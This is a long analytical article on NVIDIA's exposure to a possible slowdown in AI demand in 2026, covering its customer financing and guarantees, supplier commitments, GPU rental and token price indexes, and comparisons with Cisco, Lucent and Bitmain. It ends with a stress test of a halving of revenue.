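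The backstop reduces what the neocloud earns from renting out its GPUs, but the neocloud might not get the loan without it. Nishball and colleagues think NVIDIA mainly wants to broaden its market. If lenders will finance only GPUs that a hyperscaler has promised to rent, NVIDIA will depend on hyperscalers, which are developing alternatives to its chips.

### Does NVIDIA's money inflate demand?

Critics call these deals circular financing. They argue that NVIDIA is paying for some of its own sales, so its revenue overstates what users of AI are willing to pay for. They also worry that NVIDIA's investments, guarantees and chip sales would all suffer together if AI companies did worse than expected. Investors in NVIDIA's debt seem to share some of this concern. In July 2026 there were reports that NVIDIA might guarantee up to $250 billion for OpenAI, and the annual price of insuring $10 million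 of NVIDIA's debt against default rose from $40,000 to $82,000, according to figures from Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial quoted by Gerut.

Kress answered the critics on the August earnings call. She said that use of AI laboratories' products is growing fast and that the laboratories are short of computing power, not customers. She also said that independent lenders still examine every neocloud deal, and that NVIDIA could supply its systems to someone else if a partner's plans changed. "We're not making loans," she said. That is true, but a company that guarantees a loan takes on much of the lender's risk, so the lender examines the deal less skeptically.

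The sums are large but much smaller than NVIDIA's revenue, which will be about $424 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 if the company meets its current forecast.

| Support for customers | Amount | As a share of $424bn |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investments in leading AI laboratories, August 2026 | nearly $50bn | 12% |
| Further share purchases promised, July 2026 | $25bn | 6% |
| Commitments under agreements with AI clouds, July 2026 | $36bn | 8% |
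| Maximum guarantees, October 2026 | $118bn | 28% |

Adding these amounts together could overstate the total, because the first two may overlap and the last two cover payments, over periods of up to 20 years, that NVIDIA may never have to make. Tunguz (2026), an investor, counts $101 billion in equity that NVIDIA holds in AI startups and neoclouds. His figure covers more companies than the table's first row, and it may include some of the $23.7 billion that NVIDIA's holdings gained in value in the six months to July.

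If the whole $50 billion caused new orders, at $2 for every dollar invested, those orders would total $100 billion, or about 16% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026 and 2027 combined. The investments could therefore explain a meaningful part of NVIDIA's sales, but not most of them. The true effect on sales so far is probably smaller. NVIDIA could not make enough chips for everyone who wanted them, so if one laboratory had lacked the money for its chips, another customer would probably have bought them. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling next year, but supply would allow only about 70%.

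This argument is weaker for the years ahead. Customers tend to overstate their needs in a shortage, and cloud companies base their forecasts partly on contracts with the laboratories that NVIDIA supports. The Ohio guarantee is meant to secure sales from fiscal 2029 onward, when chips may no longer be scarce.

NVIDIA also gives some customers longer to pay. In the July quarter, the average time it waited for payment rose from 45 days to 60. At that quarter's sales, 15 more days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit. Tunguz connects this to a slowdown among hyperscalers, whose purchases had grown 13% from the previous quarter, compared with 25% for other data center customers. He thinks NVIDIA was financing the buyers that made up for the slowdown. But NVIDIA said the longer terms went to certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which would exclude many neoclouds. And in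 the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers were again growing faster than sales to other data center customers, at 23% compared with 18%.

### What NVIDIA owes its own suppliers

NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers are much larger than its support for customers. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The $111 billion increase from July to October nearly equaled NVIDIA's revenue for that quarter.

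NVIDIA said the July increase was mainly for memory. Memory had also become much more expensive, so the total could have risen a good deal even without NVIDIA ordering more chips. Long contracts gave it some control over these costs, but it could not avoid them. It forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027, down from 74.8%. Birmingham wrote that NVIDIA was raising its own prices by about 15%, which he considered dangerous while customers' returns on AI were still unknown.

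Of the $279 billion, NVIDIA had to pay $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. The products it expects to sell in the two quarters to January 2027 will cost it only about $66 billion, so part of the $92 billion probably pays for stock or capacity for the following year. By November, Kress was telling investors that the supply agreements extended through the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

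The supply figure leaves out NVIDIA's other commitments, such as those for cloud services, data center leases and share purchases. With those included, its commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That total seems to exclude the guarantees, since the equivalent items in July totaled $422 billion without them.

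Whether $390 billion in commitments is too much depends on how fast NVIDIA grows. In November the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%, which implies revenue of roughly $740 billion. At the gross margin of 72% to 73% that Kress expects, the products sold that year would cost NVIDIA about $204 billion, so the commitments would cover a little less than two years of purchases. If revenue stayed at its October 2026 level, they would cover about three years.

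## What rents, unsold servers and customers' sales show about AI demand

NVIDIA has promised its suppliers $390 billion, so it matters how early anyone could spot a fall in demand. Revenue would be a late sign, because sales can keep rising while NVIDIA works through a backlog. Prices may give an earlier warning. In 2022, used GPU prices were falling months before NVIDIA's sales fell.

Used AI servers are sold too, but mostly through brokers who publish nothing. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* compares this market to Bitcoin mining in 2020, when the firm began tracking ASIC prices. Hashrate Index now also tracks asking prices for new and refurbished H100 servers. Rental prices are easier to follow and can change from day to day.

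### How the rental indexes work

Several companies publish GPU rental prices, and they don't all measure the same thing. Ornn uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Silicon Data publishes a daily rent for each major chip, with separate H100 and A100 rents for neoclouds and hyperscalers. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, and the exchange operator CME planned to launch futures with it in October, according to Markets Media's *Compute becomes currency of the AI age* (2026). These futures would let neoclouds insure themselves against falling rents and traders bet on rents.

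SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of GPU rental prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces that gives hyperscalers more weight. SemiAnalysis rejects implausibly large jumps in a provider's price and replaces a missing price with the last available one for a limited time. For the H100, it also includes contract prices from a survey.

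The newest series comes from Platts, the part of S&P Global that assesses prices for oil, gas and electricity. On December 1, 2026, it began publishing 16 daily prices for the United States, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). They cover four NVIDIA chips, each offered either as ordinary on-demand rental or as a service in which the provider can interrupt the customer's work. Each combination has one price per GPU-hour and another per million tokens of output.

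These differences in method can produce very different prices. In mid-October an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices leave out discounts, and a provider with nothing left to rent may keep advertising its old price.

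An index's price also depends on how it weights different providers. Suppose a hyperscaler charges $10 an hour for a B200, a neocloud $5 and a marketplace $4.50. The simple average is $6.50, but if the hyperscaler counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the average is $7.38. Two careful firms could therefore publish quite different prices for the same chip on the same day, so an investor learns more from following one index over time than from comparing two.

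Even changes in rental prices can mislead. SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the midpoint of its range for one-year contracts rose 36%, from about $1.73 to $2.35, and on-demand H100s sold out. Anyone watching only the composite would have missed the start of a shortage, and could miss the start of a glut in the same way.

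### Rents in 2026

Rents fell for every major chip in 2025, but in early 2026 on-demand rents at neoclouds rose by 15% to 20% for the A100, H100 and B200. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had expected rents to keep falling forever.

Ornn's index moved much more. According to Tunguz, the B200's price on the index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, and its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. He links the jumps to the release of new AI models. That is plausible because a popular model needs a lot of computing power at once, but companies release major models so often that almost any jump will fall close to a release.

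The rise continued into the autumn. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its pay-as-you-go prices from October 1, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. In November the spot rent of a B200 was 28% higher than in May, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and those on 24-month contracts 14%. On November 21, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the B200 at $6.94 an hour.

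Spot rents rose twice as much as two-year rents, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease. But earlier, in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price for long contracts because they were desperate to secure GPUs.

By October, long contracts were far cheaper. That month, Huang said a gigawatt of AI equipment costs about $50 billion and can earn $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared that revenue with data center companies' disclosures and found that only short contracts paid so much. The last column below converts the figures to a rough hourly rent per GPU, again assuming each needs 2 kilowatts.

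| Contract | Length | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40m | $9.10 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | over $20m | over $4.50 |
| IREN's contract with NVIDIA | 5 years | $18.2m–$18.7m | $4.20 |
| Nscale's average | 5 years | $13.45m | $3.10 |
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7m | $2.20 |

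Building and equipping the site costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year over five years, so the Microsoft contract would barely cover it. A short contract at $40 million per megawatt a year would recover the full cost in less than 18 months, but only if rents stayed that high.

The gap between short-term and long-term rents gives some idea of how far customers expect rents to fall. If rent starts at $40 million per megawatt and falls by 40% a year, it averages $18.4 million over five years, about what NVIDIA agreed to pay IREN. Customers probably expect a smaller fall than that, because data center companies accept a lower price for a long contract that helps them borrow, and prices would be lower in contracts signed before this year's rise. Even so, hardly anyone seems willing to pay today's short-term rent for five years.

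### Unsold servers

Reports of a surplus began to appear at the end of November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply over the previous few weeks. Brokers told the publication that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh wrote that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its data centers around Memphis, had cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

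These reports don't necessarily contradict the indexes. Silicon Data compared all of November with May, so rents could have fallen late in the month and still been well above their spring level. SpaceX's new price is also far higher than the $6.94 Silicon Data gave for a B200, so the 29% cut may partly have brought an unusually expensive supplier closer to the market price.

Parekh attributes some of the extra supply to a US rule that took effect on November 19. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. If Chinese customers have to leave, the GPUs they were using become available to others, and rents can fall even if demand from other customers hasn't fallen.

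A surplus of this kind should not last long. Li of Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8% a month. If the rule freed 5% of the total, the surplus would equal only about three weeks of normal growth. Other customers would soon absorb it if their needs kept growing at their old pace. But the rule also removes customers who would have needed more GPUs next year, so the data centers that served them will order fewer chips, which is a lasting loss for NVIDIA.

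The rule cannot explain everything, because it had been in force for only 11 days when the first reports appeared, although data center owners may have prepared for it earlier. It also doesn't explain why startups in other countries rented more than they needed, which looks more like the over-ordering that Lee and colleagues described.

Spare GPUs can push rents down quickly. If a startup has promised to pay $4 an hour for GPUs whether or not it uses them, it is better off subletting them at $2 than leaving them idle. A neocloud deciding whether to buy new GPUs would need a much higher rent. NVIDIA loses sales only later, if customers sublet from one another instead of signing the contracts that would pay for new chips.

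Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Short-term capacity costs two to four times as much as capacity on a five-year contract, so a laboratory might return it just because cheaper capacity became available. That would be bad for SpaceX, but it would not mean that Anthropic needed less computing power overall.

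### Cheaper tokens and slower spending

Rents show what AI companies will pay for computing power, but some of that money comes from investors rather than customers. A laboratory that has just raised $20 billion can keep bidding for GPUs even if its sales are disappointing. How much it sells, and at what price, is therefore a separate test of demand.

Token prices have fallen while rents have risen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He reports that AI use has surged but growth in spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told him that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

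A few customers account for most AI use. Yicai (2026), in *AI周期走到“加时赛”*, reports figures cited by Jing Sima, a strategist at BCA Research. About 20% of customers consume 80% of tokens. The top 1% spend more than $7,000 a month and the median customer about $11. If spending is divided the same way as tokens and the heavy users cut theirs by 10%, everyone else would have to spend 40% more to make up for it.

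Silicon Data's token index fell from $0.79 per million tokens on November 14 to $0.65 a week later. Part of the drop may reflect a shift to cheaper models rather than price cuts, because the index weights each model by how much people use it. Suppose one model costs $1.50 per million tokens and another costs 20 cents. If the expensive model's share of use drops from 45% to 35%, the index falls from about 79 cents to 65 although neither price has changed. The index also draws its usage data from services that route requests among many providers, and their customers may be especially quick to switch to a cheaper model.

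Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. But a GPU-hour and a token are different units, and the comparison depends on how many tokens a GPU produces:

profit per GPU-hour = tokens per hour × price per token − rent − other costs

A B200 that rents for $6.94 an hour has to process 8.8 million tokens an hour to cover its rent when a million tokens sell for 79 cents, and 10.7 million when they sell for 65 cents. A company can make up the difference with better software, a smaller model or a newer chip, and the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than arithmetic speed. The fall in token prices therefore doesn't prove that margins are shrinking, though an 18% drop in one week is hard for any company to offset immediately.

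Falling token prices may increase orders for chips. If prices halve and customers use three times as many tokens, their spending rises by 50%. If they use only 1.5 times as many, spending falls by a quarter, but the laboratories still need more computing power unless their efficiency improves as fast as usage grows. In that case, rents could stay high for a while as the laboratories' finances got worse.

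OpenAI's sales partly support this concern. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and the company had expected nearly 20% more, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). The figure combines subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, so it changes quickly when demand does. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the shortfall, attributed it to slowing demand from businesses and consumers. A source told CNBC that OpenAI believes its broader trends remain strong. The company has also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

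The missing revenue, almost $10 billion a year, is small next to NVIDIA's sales. If OpenAI had spent all of it on renting GPUs at $5 an hour, it could have rented about 230,000 year-round. At an assumed $50,000 each, including a share of the rack, those GPUs would cost about $11 billion, or a tenth of NVIDIA's revenue in one quarter. The larger danger is that the shortfall hurts OpenAI's credit, because cloud companies borrow against its promises to pay for computing power in future years.

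A weak quarter at OpenAI could also mean that customers moved to a competitor. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, more than OpenAI took in over three months, judging by its annualized figure. Together the two companies take in roughly $30 billion a quarter, while NVIDIA takes in $116 billion. The gap shows how much of the equipment depends on future growth, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because NVIDIA's chips last for years and many of them serve search engines, advertising and other businesses.

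### How long a GPU stays useful

A company that buys a GPU spreads the chip's cost over the years it expects to use it. The number of years it chooses can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of systems and earns $28 million a year from them after running costs. If it assumes a life of five years, it deducts $20 million a year and reports a profit of $8 million. If it assumes three years, it deducts $33.3 million and reports a loss of $5.3 million, though its cash is the same in both cases.

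This choice greatly affects the profits that large cloud companies report. Sima cites a forecast that hyperscalers will hold about $2.5 trillion of AI assets by 2030. With depreciation of 20% a year, they would deduct $500 billion annually, more than their combined profits of about $400 billion last year. A three-year life would raise the deduction to more than $800 billion. Skeptics argue for a shorter life because NVIDIA now releases a better chip every year, and an old chip may become too expensive to run well before it wears out.

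Rents for older chips are the best available test. SemiAnalysis publishes the range of rents for the middle half of one-year H100 contracts. The table uses the midpoint of that range and assumes the owner signs a new contract each year and keeps the chip rented all the time.

| Contract signed | Rent per hour | Rent for the year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | $26,700 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | $20,600 |
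| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $17,100 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $21,000 |

If an H100 and its share of the server and network cost $40,000, and running costs are 8% of that a year, the owner earns back the purchase price in about two years, before interest. The chip earns more in its fourth year than in its third, so anyone who predicted in 2023 that an H100 would be nearly worthless after three years was wrong.

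Rents have held up even for older chips. On November 21 the A100, which NVIDIA released in 2020, rented for $1.64 an hour, or 53% of the H100's $3.10, although it does only about a third as much arithmetic. The newer B200 does a little over twice as much as the H100 and rented for 2.2 times the price. Customers therefore got no discount per unit of arithmetic for using older chips, which makes sense only if they could not get enough new ones.

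The weakness of this test is that rents for old chips have been high during a shortage, and nobody has yet seen what happens to them in a glut. If an A100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1 kilowatt, its electricity costs 10 cents an hour at the price used in the earlier mining examples. Its owner would rather rent it out for 30 cents an hour than switch it off. An old GPU can stay in use for many years while earning a small fraction of what its owner expected, much as miners kept running their cards after mining no longer earned enough to justify buying new ones.

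Sima therefore treats rents for older chips as an early warning. She argues that when these weaken, large customers are usually waiting for the next generation and small ones have already started cutting their budgets. In July she saw a slight warning, as rents slipped for old chips but held firm for new ones. Between May and November, the B200's rent rose clearly more than the H100's and A100's. So far, rents for old chips have mostly fallen relative to those for new ones, as one would expect when better chips arrive. It would be more worrying if rents for all chips fell together.

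### The share price

NVIDIA's shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 even though the company reported record sales. They dropped 14% on November 20, and NVIDIA had lost $2.6 trillion in market value over seven weeks, according to *SEC examines Nvidia's accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The shares fell more than 20% that week, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

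Investors had several worries besides demand, so the fall in NVIDIA's share price may not have been a sign that demand was weakening. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*. Five days later The Wall Street Journal reported a civil investigation by the SEC, which in 2022 had penalized NVIDIA over its disclosures about mining. The shares fell 14% on the day Reuters reported that the investigation covered possible accounting issues.

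Dina reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and that neither Reuters nor The New York Times could identify the accounting issues. The Journal said the SEC was also looking at whether NVIDIA's disclosures had misled investors. Reuters and the Times both noted that NVIDIA began reporting revenue last year by the location of each customer's headquarters instead of its billing address. Singapore then disappeared from the list of countries, after sales billed there had grown 70% to $104 billion. The New Indian Express noted that nobody had established a connection between this change and the investigation.

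The change could still matter for judging demand. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of NVIDIA's chips, over suspected shipments to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully. If some of the sales billed in Singapore served Chinese users, stricter enforcement could end those sales even if worldwide demand for AI did not fall. Many multinational companies buy through Singapore for ordinary reasons, so a billing address there does not show who used the chips.

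The timing gives a rough way to separate the causes. A seven-week decline that ended on November 20 must have begun in early October, more than a month before the resignation and the reports of an investigation, so those events cannot explain its first weeks. Phillips describes a wider fall in AI shares as investors lost patience waiting for profits. The sudden drops in mid-November fit the news about the company much better, since the rental indexes showed no collapse in demand that week.

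On December 4, hours after the Journal's story on OpenAI's sales, Semafor reported that NVIDIA would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly filing. NVIDIA's shares fell almost 8%. According to Deutscher, AMD fell 8%, Broadcom almost 8% and Intel 7%, although none of them had a late filing. CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily and has OpenAI as a customer, fell 12%. If the filing had been the main cause, NVIDIA should have fallen further than the other chipmakers. Worry about OpenAI fits the pattern better, although investors may also have feared that trouble in NVIDIA's accounts was a sign of trouble across its industry. Anthropic's shares rose 4%, so investors were not selling everything connected with AI.

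NVIDIA missed the deadline, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia misses Friday deadline to file its 10-Q* (2026) reported the next day, citing CNBC. Kress had told investors on December 1 that "we needed to work through a little bit more of our risks". Companies usually file soon after announcing their results, and NVIDIA had announced its own more than two weeks before the deadline. But a delay doesn't show that the reported revenue is wrong.

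## How exposed NVIDIA is if AI demand slows

NVIDIA made an annual profit through both mining busts, partly because miners never supplied more than about a sixth of its annual revenue. In the three months to October 2026, 93% of its revenue came from data centers. A slowdown in AI would therefore hurt NVIDIA much more than losing the miners did, unless AI demand falls less steeply than mining demand did.

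### Mining and AI demand compared

| | Cryptocurrency mining | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What drives demand | Coin prices, mainly ether's | Sales of AI services, and expectations of future sales |
| Buyers | Many thousands of miners, mostly buying through shops and card makers | A few hyperscalers (52% of revenue), plus neoclouds, laboratories, governments and businesses |
| Contracts | Hardly any | Many multi-year contracts between cloud companies and their customers, but few with NVIDIA |
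| Other uses for the chips | Games | Other data center work, a much smaller market |
| Resale | Used cards competed with new gaming cards | Used systems compete with new ones, often as cheap rentals |
| Share of NVIDIA's revenue | About 12% from May 2017 to July 2018 on Prysm's estimate, and perhaps 16% in fiscal 2022 | Up to 93% |

AI demand has a sounder basis than mining demand did. An AI company with more chips can serve more customers, while miners only divided the same coins among more cards. Ethereum's developers ended mining on their network with one software change, and nobody can end AI use that way. Hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, so they can keep buying chips through a bad year if they want to.

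NVIDIA also depends less on any one laboratory than it did. In August 2026 NVIDIA said that a single laboratory had been driving construction a year earlier and that several were now expanding. If one failed, the others could take over some of its customers and GPUs. But they raise money from many of the same investors, who could lose confidence in all of them at once.

Other differences make NVIDIA more exposed. When gaming revenue collapsed in 2022, Data Center revenue held steady. NVIDIA no longer has a second business that large relative to its main one. Its sales outside data centers were $8.2 billion in the October quarter, less than its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, and would have to grow more than sevenfold to make up for a halving of Data Center revenue.

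Used equipment would also go back into the same weak market. Miners sold their old cards to gamers, but a bankrupt neocloud's GPUs would go to other AI companies, which would probably be cutting back too.

Few of the AI industry's long contracts oblige anyone to buy from NVIDIA. In its quarterly report for July, NVIDIA (2026) expected $3.2 billion in remaining revenue from contracts longer than a year. On the same date, it had promised its suppliers $279 billion. The $3.2 billion excludes shorter contracts, so it is far from the whole order book. But if cloud companies decided not to buy chips in fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028), NVIDIA could make very few of them buy, and its own commitments for that year already came to $88 billion.

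### Cisco after the internet boom

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. Its shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the world's most valuable company at about $560 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Many of its customers were telecom companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks. Much of this construction was based on a forecast that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, according to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*. That would be more than twelvefold growth in a year, but traffic was actually growing about twofold.

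Parts were scarce in 2000, so Cisco ordered far ahead to secure its supply, much as NVIDIA does now. Customers' orders to Cisco then went from growing by about 70% a year to shrinking by about 30% within a few months. Quarterly revenue fell 36%, from $6.75 billion in the three months to January 2001 to $4.30 billion two quarters later. In the quarter between, Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for surplus inventory, almost half of that quarter's revenue. Bankrupt telecom companies also sold nearly new Cisco equipment at large discounts.

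| Cisco's fiscal year (ends in July) | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $18.9bn | $2.7bn |
| 2001 | $22.3bn | −$1.0bn |
| 2002 | $18.9bn | $1.9bn |
| 2003 | $18.9bn | $3.6bn |
| 2004 | $22.0bn | $4.4bn |
| 2005 | $24.8bn | $5.7bn |

Cisco was profitable again within a year, and its revenue passed the 2001 figure in fiscal 2005. But its shares fell from about $80 in March 2000 to less than $9 in October 2002, and they did not close above their old peak until December 2025. The fall in Cisco's sales was an example of the investment accelerator, because internet traffic kept growing throughout but customers had already bought enough equipment for several years of growth.

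Relative to its size, Cisco entered its slump with a stronger balance sheet than NVIDIA has now. In July 2001 Cisco had no debt and $18.5 billion in cash and investments, equal to ten months of revenue. In July 2026 NVIDIA had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, less than eight weeks of revenue, and owed $33 billion on its bonds. NVIDIA chose to hold so little cash. In the six months to July 2026 its operations produced $74 billion and it raised $25 billion by selling bonds, but it spent $45 billion on share buybacks and dividends and $42 billion on shares in other companies. It could stop most of this spending quickly, and its profit margins are far higher than Cisco's were.

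### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent, the former equipment division of AT&T, went further than Cisco in lending to customers. By late 2000 it had promised them about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 24% of its annual revenue. One borrower was Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to businesses. It went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

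Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over the next two fiscal years, about an eighth of its $28 billion in net losses. The collapse in sales did far more damage, with revenue falling from $21.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2003. The shares, which had traded above $80 in late 1999, fell below $1, and Lucent merged with its French competitor Alcatel in 2006.

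NVIDIA's maximum guarantees of $118 billion are 28% of its expected revenue this fiscal year, slightly more than Lucent's share. But NVIDIA earns much more on its sales. Its guarantees equal about four and a half months of operating income at October's rate, while Lucent's promises equaled more than six years of its fiscal 2000 net income. Most of NVIDIA's guarantees also won't start until fiscal 2029. But like Lucent's loans, they could cause losses at a bad time. A customer that can't pay its rent won't be buying chips either, so NVIDIA would have to pay on its guarantees just when its sales were falling.

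### Bitmain and chips with one use

Bitmain, a Chinese company, is the leading maker of ASICs for mining Bitcoin. It took in $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018, nearly all of it from mining machines. As the price of Bitcoin fell, Bitmain wrote down almost $400 million of inventory, and it reportedly lost about $500 million in the following three months. It laid off much of its staff and dropped its plan to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

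In the same winter, NVIDIA's distributors could sell leftover mid-range cards to gamers, although this took a couple of quarters. Bitmain could sell only to miners. It survived until the price of Bitcoin recovered and miners started buying again.

AI systems fall between gaming cards and Bitmain machines. If OpenAI canceled an order, NVIDIA could sell the racks to Meta or a neocloud, so it is well protected against the failure of a single customer. It is much less protected against a fall in AI spending as a whole, which would make a rack of AI GPUs more like a Bitmain machine than a gaming card. Before the AI boom, NVIDIA's entire data center business brought in less than $4 billion a quarter, so scientific computing and other uses could absorb only a small part of what it now makes.

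### How H20 sales ended

NVIDIA has already lost one large AI market overnight. It had designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier US limits on exports to China, but on April 9, 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it would need a license to export it. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

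The company took a $4.5 billion charge, a little over half of one quarter's lost sales, for H20 stock and for purchases it could no longer use. It had first expected a $5.5 billion charge but found other uses for some of the materials. Total revenue still rose, from $44.1 billion in the April quarter to $46.7 billion in the next, because customers elsewhere wanted more Blackwell systems than NVIDIA could supply. In a general slowdown, NVIDIA would not have that unmet demand to make up for lost sales.

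China's government can also end sales. In its July report, NVIDIA said that the United States had licensed small shipments of a better chip, the H200, but Chinese authorities had restricted purchases. NVIDIA shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed and took another charge, of $0.4 billion. Each H200 also has to pass through the United States for inspection, which triggers a 25% import tariff that NVIDIA has had to pay itself.

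NVIDIA may still lose more business this way. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue in the July quarter, or 8% of the total, although NVIDIA shipped very few data center chips to China itself. Some of these customers probably put the chips in data centers abroad, a practice the US rule of November 2026 now restricts. Others may be companies such as Lenovo that sell servers and PCs worldwide, so the 8% only roughly indicates how much revenue the rule could cost NVIDIA.

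### What would happen if revenue halved

The NVIDIA results for the October quarter make a simple stress test possible:

operating income = revenue × gross margin − operating expenses

The table keeps operating expenses at $9.2 billion and varies the margin.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026, actual | $115.8bn | 74.8% | $77.5bn |
| Half the revenue, same margin | $57.9bn | 74.8% | $34.1bn |
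| Half the revenue, margin of fiscal 2022 | $57.9bn | 64.9% | $28.4bn |
| Same number of chips at half the price | $57.9bn | 49.6% | $19.5bn |
| Half the revenue, margin of the July 2022 quarter | $57.9bn | 43.5% | $16.0bn |

Halving the October quarter's revenue would only return it to about its level a year earlier, when NVIDIA took in $57.0 billion and had operating income of $36.0 billion. At the October quarter's margin, revenue would have to fall 89%, to $12.3 billion, before the company made an operating loss. The room for a fall is shrinking slightly, because NVIDIA expects a margin of 71% to 72% and operating expenses of about $11.0 billion in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer. With those figures, half of the October quarter's revenue would leave operating income of about $30 billion.

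All of these results assume that NVIDIA could cut its purchases as fast as its sales fell, which its supply commitments would make difficult. The products it sold in the October quarter cost it $29.2 billion, so its $390 billion of commitments would cover about 13 quarters at that rate, or 27 if sales halved. Its commitments were much smaller before its earlier gluts.

| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of sales that quarter | Quarters covered |
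|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | $1.56bn | $1.26bn | 1.2 |
| May 2022 | $9.59bn | $2.86bn | 3.4 |
| January 2026 | $95.2bn | $17.0bn | 5.6 |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $29.2bn | 13.4 |

It is more realistic to assume that NVIDIA would have to pay for everything it has ordered. In July it owed suppliers $175 billion for fiscal 2028 and 2029 together. If those payments have since grown in line with the total, they now come to about $245 billion. With revenue at half its October level for both years, NVIDIA would have

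$463bn revenue − $245bn to suppliers − $74bn operating expenses = $144bn

left before tax. The gross margin no longer matters, because NVIDIA would pay for the parts whether or not it sold them. Quarterly revenue of about $40 billion would bring the $144 billion down to zero. That is two-thirds less than in October 2026, but only slightly less than the $44.1 billion NVIDIA took in during the three months to April 2025.

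This threshold depends on when the newest commitments fall due. If the whole $111 billion increase since July were due in those two years, the threshold would rise to $45 billion a quarter, and if none of it were, the threshold would fall to $31 billion. NVIDIA may also need to buy parts that its commitments don't cover, which would raise the threshold.

### What the stress test leaves out

NVIDIA could probably get out of some purchases, since it says that in certain cases it can cancel, reschedule or change supply agreements before placing a firm order, sometimes at a cost. It doesn't say how much of the total this covers. Its suppliers might also want some capacity back while memory is scarce, but this would help NVIDIA least in an AI slump, because AI demand is a large part of why memory is scarce.

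The 2022 glut gives a very rough idea of the possible write-offs. In May 2022 NVIDIA had $12.75 billion of inventory and supply commitments, and its inventory charges for that fiscal year equaled 17% of that. The same share of today's commitments and July's $32 billion of inventory combined would be about $72 billion, slightly less than one quarter's operating income at October's rate. Today's commitments extend much further into the future, so NVIDIA has longer to renegotiate them, but its forecasts also have more time to go wrong. Even during the shortage, NVIDIA charged $2.1 billion for surplus stock and purchases in the six months to July, about 5% of its cost of sales.

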